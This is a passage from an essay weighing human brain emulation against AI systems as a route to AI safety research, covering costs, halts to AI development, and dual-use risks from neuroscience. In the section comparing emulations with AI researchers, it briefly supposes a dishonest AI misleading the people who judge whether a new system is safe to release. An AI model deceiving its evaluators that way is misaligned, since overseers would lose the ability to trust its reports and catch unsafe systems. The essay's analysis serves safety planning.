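Chips will also get cheaper, though that will make AI cheaper as well. The cost of a subjective hour would have to halve between five and six times to fall from $8,000 to $200. If it halved every four years (an invented rate), that would take about 21 years, so the price might become reasonable around the time Schons expects the first human emulation.

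### Why the plan needs a long halt

The essay's author expects AI that can do most human intellectual work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. On Schons's schedule, emulation would come too late. The remaining hope is that advanced AI could build emulations very quickly, but the essay's author thinks that biology would still set the pace:

1. Researchers first have to learn how neurons change with experience. They can grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them and then take them apart to see what changed, but the neurons need one to three months to mature. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many the project would need.
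2. They then have to emulate a whole mouse to find out whether the method works. Each attempt might take two months.
3. Only then should they scan a person. The chemical preparation takes several weeks, however many machines they have. Finishing the scan in three months instead of a year would take about 64,000 microscopes.

Researchers can't safely skip ahead because scanning destroys the brain, so they can't go back if they later discover that they needed to measure another molecule. The essay's author estimates about six months if the project spends roughly $10 billion and everything works the first time, but considers more than a year realistic. Even that leaves little time to find out whether an emulation's motivations last.

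An AI that could do all this in a year could probably also do alignment research, and could help build its own successors. If AI development continued during that year, other systems would have overtaken the emulated researchers by the time they were running. The plan therefore works only if the world stops developing more powerful AI for long enough to build the emulations and get useful work from them.

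The halt would also have to begin at the right moment. If AI development stops too early, the AI won't be good enough to speed up neuroscience. If it stops too late, people may already have lost control, or may be using an AI they don't trust to build emulations that were meant to be more trustworthy. A narrow AI that could do only neuroscience would make the timing less difficult.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown that would give "an extra year or two". Building the first emulated researcher would take about that long, leaving little time for her to do anything. AI would also keep improving during the slowdown, though less quickly.

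The essay's author models a halt as having the same chance of collapsing every month. If L is its average length, the chance that it lasts for at least t years is:

P = e^(−t/L)

Suppose the project needs two years, one to build the emulations and one for them to work.

| Average length of halt | Chance that it lasts two years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% |
| 2 years | 37% |
| 5 years | 67% |
| 10 years | 82% |

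Real agreements don't collapse at a constant rate, and one that survives its first year may well become more stable. The model still shows that a halt isn't enough if its average length only matches the project's. The essay's author gives only about a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would also agree to such a halt. That number is the product of several guesses, so it is best read as "unlikely".

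With a much earlier and longer halt, like the one MIRI wants, researchers would have several decades and might emulate a human without help from advanced AI. Money spent now would then matter much more. The essay estimates that $100 million spent before advanced AI arrives would bring the first emulation forward by only about nine days, mainly because the AI would soon redo most of the work. That would not happen if the halt came before such AI existed.

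Governments would also have to let emulation projects keep their chips. From the outside, a data centre with 20,000 H100s running an emulation looks just like one training a new AI. Inspectors would need a way to tell them apart, because the emulation's owners could cheat by training an AI instead.

### AI systems as the alternative

Anthropic is already working on an alternative to emulated researchers. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described the company's automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that carry out alignment research. These systems don't need brain scans or a years-long halt to AI development before they can start.

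AI models are also far cheaper than emulations. The essay's author estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model. Future models may be larger, but even if each copy needed 100 chips, the same hardware could run 200 of them. The author also estimates that a short piece of writing would cost about a million times as much from an emulation as from an AI model.

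Price matters most when people can check the results. If a thousand AI researchers propose experiments and most of the proposals are bad, human colleagues can discard the bad ones and still benefit from the rest. An emulated researcher would add little to that work. She would be more useful for deciding whether a new system is safe to release, where a dishonest AI could mislead everyone and people might not notice a mistake until it was too late.

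But living people can make those judgements too, at $200 an hour, without any doubt about whether they are accurate copies. An emulation is worth paying for only if the work is too hard to check for it to be left to an AI, and there is too much of it for the trusted people available. This could happen if AI researchers produced safety arguments much faster than people could read them. A hundred emulations running at five times human speed would then be like 500 extra reviewers, as long as they weren't all copies of one person.

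AI labour might make emulation possible sooner, so the two are not entirely rivals. But only AI labour will be available for the next several years.

### Could the research itself be dangerous?

Others might use the results of a brain emulation project to build neuromorphic AI before anyone has been emulated, as Bostrom feared. The project would then have hastened the kind of AI it was meant to forestall.

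The Effective Altruism Forum post that warned against filling gaps in a scan with machine learning makes a more detailed case. Its author calls the intermediate results partial brain emulations. One example is an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over many days, and another might be the learning method of the cortex. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A brain has many parts that differ in how hard they are to measure and model, so researchers will understand some of them years before others.
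2. A human emulation needs nearly all of those parts, including the ones that make people care about each other. An AI developer can make use of a single one.
3. AI companies have more money and more engineers than emulation projects, and plenty of practice at turning ideas into products.
4. Anyone who has solved between 5% and 95% of the problem has therefore probably helped AI developers and not yet helped safety.

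The post also considers some ways around this. A secret project might keep its discoveries to itself, but it would need many people for a long time, and some of them would leave or talk. A project could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but it would probably fail without simplified models of neurons, and its tools would be useful to others anyway. It could leave out learning, which is likely to be the most valuable part for AI developers, but then the emulation couldn't do research. The post cites Flourish, a company that has reportedly raised $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm", as a sign that there would be buyers.

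The main evidence on the other side is how little AI has taken from neuroscience so far. The 2026 essay lists 20 important advances in machine learning and gives neuroscience a direct part in two of them, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. It then estimates the effect of spending $100 million on emulation:

3% of AI progress due to neuroscience × 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending ≈ 0.2% of a year

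That is a little under a day. With less favourable guesses, it comes to about four days.

The forum post has a fair reply, that neuroscience has given AI little because it hasn't got very far, and an emulation project can't succeed without getting much further. The essay's calculation also spreads the risk evenly over all relevant research, but a project aimed at how brains learn is more likely than most to find something AI developers want. If such a project had a 1% chance of a discovery that brought advanced AI forward by five years, it would bring advanced AI forward by about 18 days in expectation.

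By the essay's estimates, the same $100 million would bring emulation forward by about nine days. A day of progress in emulation isn't worth exactly as much as a day of progress in AI, but the research looks mildly helpful if it speeds up AI by one day and harmful if it speeds it up by 18. Nobody knows the chance of such a discovery well enough to say which figure is right.

It makes more sense to judge different kinds of brain research separately. Byrnes argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, looks good for AI safety. He reasoned, roughly, that a wiring map helps most with understanding the steering circuits, including those behind human social instincts. Safety researchers want to understand these circuits, and AI companies have shown little interest in them. The cortex's learning method is more dangerous to discover, and finding it probably depends less on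 a wiring map. The forum post's author partly accepts this exception for connectomics.

Safety-minded funders therefore face an awkward choice. Wiring maps of animals seem fairly safe to fund, but they don't remove the main obstacle to a lasting emulation, which is not knowing the update rules. Research on update rules would remove that obstacle, but it is also the research AI developers would most like to have.

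### Two transitions instead of one

Even if emulation arrives first and goes well, the world will probably still face Bostrom's second transition, to more capable AI. Let e be the risk of disaster from emulation, a the risk from AI if emulations never exist, and b the risk from AI if emulated researchers have helped to prepare for it. Emulation first is safer only if:

(1 − e) × (1 − b) > 1 − a

If a is 30% and e is 10% (both invented), the emulated researchers have to reduce the AI risk to about 22% to break even. Bostrom also worries that the project could produce neuromorphic AI instead. If the chance of that were one in four, and neuromorphic AI carried a 40% risk of disaster, they would have to reduce the AI risk to about 18.5%.

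A few hundred excellent emulated researchers with time to think could make a large difference to AI safety. But emulated workers could speed up AI development just as easily as safety research, and a company that rented them would have good commercial reasons to use them for development. The transition to advanced AI might then follow within a year or two of the transition to emulations.

In a 2014 study of the risks of emulation itself, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded that it would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slow and expensive computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before understanding them fully. The chip estimates give their first point some support. If an emulation needs 20,000 chips, the first few can't quickly become millions, and society has time to react. But if scanning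 takes until the 2090s and chips keep improving, the first successful emulation could have a million copies within a week.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought computer security would also matter a lot. A thief who stole an emulated researcher's file would have a skilled worker who couldn't leave or call the police. For now, the thief would also need 20,000 chips to run the emulation. If chips become cheap enough for a safety project to run hundreds of emulations, thieves will be able to afford them too.
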